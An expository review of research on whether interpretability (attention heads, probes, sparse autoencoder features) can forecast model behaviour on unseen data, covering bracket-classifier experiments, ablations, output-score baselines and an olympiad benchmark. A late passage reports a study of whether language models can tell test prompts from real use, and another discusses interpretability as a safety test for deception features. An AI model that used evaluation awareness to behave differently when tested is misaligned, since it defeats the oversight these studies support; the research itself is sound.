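*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* attempts a forecast from familiar data alone. The researchers trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The models had one to three layers and at most about 153,000 parameters. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

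- Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Under the nesting rule, a valid string must also never close a bracket that has not been opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting, such as "())(()". The bottom row of the table shows how many more opening than closing brackets have appeared so far.

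| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened minus closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the count ends at zero and the string is valid under the counting rule. But the third bracket has no open bracket to close, so the count drops to −1 there and the string is invalid under the nesting rule. The researchers treated "invalid" as the right answer, so a model that checks nesting correctly scores 100% on the new strings and a model that only counts scores 0%.

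All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new ones, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, with the rest in between. Eighteen one-layer models, all trained without weight decay, followed a third rule and called a string valid whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. If so, even a complete account of how a model handles familiar data could miss the rule the model will use on new data.

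To make their forecasts, the researchers looked at attention heads, the Transformer components that determine how much each token draws on the others. These models give their answer at the end-of-string token, so the researchers measured each head's attention from that token to each bracket. In the example, only the third bracket has a count below zero. A head tracks nesting on this string if it gives the third bracket either more attention than every other bracket or less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated brackets with counts below zero from the rest in this way on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds.

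Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most new strings. Of all the models that did so, 68% had such a head, so some models apparently follow the rule without one. This is possible in theory even if attention is spread evenly.

The researchers then compared several ways of predicting whether a model belonged to the nesting group. The figures are AUCs on models not used in fitting.

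| Information used | Random selection of models held out | Whole training setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the fit included other models with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best predictions, so there was no need to look inside the models. When the fit left out a combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless for predicting how models with that combination would behave, but attention still helped. General statistics, such as the size of the largest attention weight, did about as well as the hierarchical heads and required no knowledge of nesting.

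The researchers also studied 79 larger models, of about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For a sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" In 59 of the models, an attention head in the first three layers focused on the main auxiliary just before the question began, and these models were more likely to use the second rule on new sentences.

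The forecast was weaker here. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule, and 85% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the rule. Predicting from the head would be right for about 72% of the models, compared with 67% for assuming that every model follows the rule. Predictions from the head had a cross-validated AUC of 0.76.

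Even so, these experiments provide a comparison that the heat-map studies lacked. All 79 models had the same architecture and perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, so neither factor could explain why they differed on new ones.

### Does a useful predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the internal features that most reliably predict errors are those that help produce the answer, but the bracket experiments suggest otherwise. To test whether the attention patterns implement the nesting rule, the researchers in those experiments made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. If the patterns implement the rule, this ablation should lower accuracy on strings with wrong nesting.

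The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend more to brackets where the count is below zero, and ablation lowered accuracy in models with these heads, as expected. Others do so only if the string also ends below zero. All the new strings end at zero, so on those strings these heads attend more to the brackets that obey the rule. Ablation raised accuracy in models with this second type of head, because the heads were suppressing the nesting rule, even though they were just as strongly associated with it. In the question-forming models, ablating the relevant heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

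The finding about suppression holds when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings. The forecasts, however, used heads classified on familiar strings, and ablating those heads tended to lower accuracy on new strings whichever type they were. A head's type can also change with the data, since a quarter of the heads that were of the second type on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. So the experiments show that a head can be a good sign of a rule and still work against it, but they don't show that the heads behind the forecasts generally do.

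The ablations also had very different effects on familiar and new strings. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Someone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter. The researchers suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones.

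Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between predicting one output and predicting a model's general behaviour. Suppose half of all training runs lead to the nesting rule, and a certain head appears in 70% of those runs and 5% of the others. A model with this head then follows the nesting rule with a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 93\%,$$

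even if removing the head would change nothing. The head may simply be a by-product of the same kind of training run. The researchers compare this to genetics, where an inherited trait such as red hair can be associated with how people respond to painkillers. But the head is present in the model for every string, so its presence can't distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Predicting a single answer requires something that changes from one input to the next and is connected with the result.

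The targets don't explain everything, because the methods differ too. Counterfactual simulation examines how the model processes the new input, whereas the forecasts about brackets use only familiar strings. The interventions also differ. Copying a value from one run to another tests whether certain activations carry that value, while flattening a head's attention tests whether the model can do without the attention pattern, which it may be able to do if it has a backup mechanism.

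Huang and colleagues' own results show that a causal role is not enough for a good prediction. Some activations in early layers had strong effects when copied between runs but were poor predictors of errors on shifted data, probably because the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the bracket models, heads that supported the nesting rule and heads that suppressed it were about equally good predictors, so knowing their causal role would not have improved the forecast. Neither study tested the two approaches directly by applying both to the same models, for example by ranking models with counterfactual simulation on familiar data.

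Most probes predict only properties of the current run, such as whether its answer is correct. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) studies models that reason at length before answering, and predicts whether such a model would give the same answer if it ran again and how sensitive the answer is to changes in the question. The paper measures both by running the model many times, then trains a forecaster to estimate the results from a single run.

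### Do internal features keep their meaning on new data?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that appears safe during training will be safe when people use it. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Some features responded to subjects such as deception or security flaws in code.

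Such a test would work only if the features keep their meaning when the data change. Templeton and colleagues reported two encouraging signs, which they called very preliminary. They had trained the autoencoders on text alone, but features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures. A feature for security flaws responded both to general discussion of such flaws and to code that contained one, so a feature learned from discussions of a danger might also detect real instances. Both signs concern whether a feature responds to a subject in a new form. Predicting behaviour is harder because, as they note, a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

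Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that only falsifiable, reproducible and predictive interpretations can help to evaluate models. They give the example of a system that translates from English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine form could then represent either "doctor" or "male", and the two can't be told apart using the training data. If the neuron represents "doctor", the system is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it represents "male", the neuron may be working correctly.

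An interpretation can therefore have the same weakness as a classifier that learned a shortcut. It fits the familiar data, but so does another interpretation that makes different predictions about new data. In this example, testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another profession would distinguish the two interpretations.

Lee and colleagues rated sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention and probing against their three standards, and none met all three. They judged that attention failed every standard, including prediction. The bracket models are a counterexample on prediction, at least for small networks with two known rules.

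Other evidence also suggests that internal features transfer poorly. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found using chat-format data, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also cite findings that an autoencoder's features depend on its training data, and that classifiers built on such features often do badly on shifted data. Changing a feature to steer a model's behaviour can work on some inputs and fail on others. This matters for methods that remove shortcuts from inside a model, because a person may judge a feature by examples from one kind of data and then remove it for all inputs.

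A probe can also transfer well and still fail to predict behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines whether language models can tell a test prompt from one in real use. When researchers rewrote the prompts, the accuracy of gemma2-9B-Instruct's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98. The information was still in the activations, but the model's answers no longer reflected it. Anyone relying on this probe would have missed the drop in accuracy. Like the early-layer activations in Huang and colleagues' study, the probe's signal reflected something the model represents whether or not its answer is correct.

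### Comparing internal signals with the model's own output

Internal evidence also has to improve on what a developer can learn from the model's output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from their premises. It said "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for kinds of argument absent from the probe's training data. The model therefore seems to hold information about validity that only internal access can reveal.

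However, most of that information was also in the output scores, which a language model gives to every possible word before producing one. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The model always answered "yes" because all the differences were on the "yes" side of zero. Moving the threshold from zero to a value chosen using other kinds of argument raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, the probe hardly improved on the score difference (0.989 against 0.980).

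Villuri and colleagues also tested the more common case, in which a model writes its answer freely and a probe predicts whether it is correct. On new data, ten features of the answer text did at least as well as probes. Researchers who claim an advantage for internal evidence should therefore compare it with the best output-based measures. Huang and colleagues compared several confidence scores, but on the price task, the score based on the "yes" or "no" token was no better than guessing, even for familiar questions (0.498). A better output score might reduce the advantage of counterfactual simulation on that task.

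Examining a model's internals seems to help most when the model is confidently wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.80–0.94 for probes and 0.44–0.64 for output-based methods. On three ordinary question sets, the advantage disappeared. Asking one model how likely its answer was to be true gave AUCs of 0.93–0.95, and an internal measure gave 0.91–0.97. Shortcuts can also cause confident errors, as in the two-feature model used earlier to explain the gradient penalty. But TruthfulQA tests false beliefs, not distribution shift, so it is unclear whether the advantage carries over.

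### A test on models that solve olympiad problems

Most of this evidence comes from small models or simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to test such methods on much stronger models. It uses problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and leading models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still solve the changed versions.

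This target combines the two earlier ones because it concerns one model's behaviour on a family of related inputs. Mathematicians create the changed versions by writing each solution as a short program with variables in place of numbers. In one geometry problem, the side lengths of a triangle can vary, and the program computes each new answer. The organisers plan to use 180 problems and at least eight models, and to exclude cases where a model's results are inconsistent. They report that such changes can systematically mislead even frontier models, including GPT-5.2.

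Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a sample of the data on which guessing would be right half the time. A probe that read the model's activations at the last token of the problem, before the reasoning began, reached an accuracy of 58.4% ± 7.5, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A classifier that used signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning reached 69.2% ± 10.1.

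Nobody knows the mechanism these models use to solve olympiad problems, so entrants can't apply counterfactual simulation directly. But the solution programs list intermediate results, such as the length of a particular line segment, and entrants could search a model's activations for these as candidate causal variables. A model may reach the right answer another way, so failing to find these values would not show that its reasoning is fragile. The organisers planned to publish the final results in December 2026.
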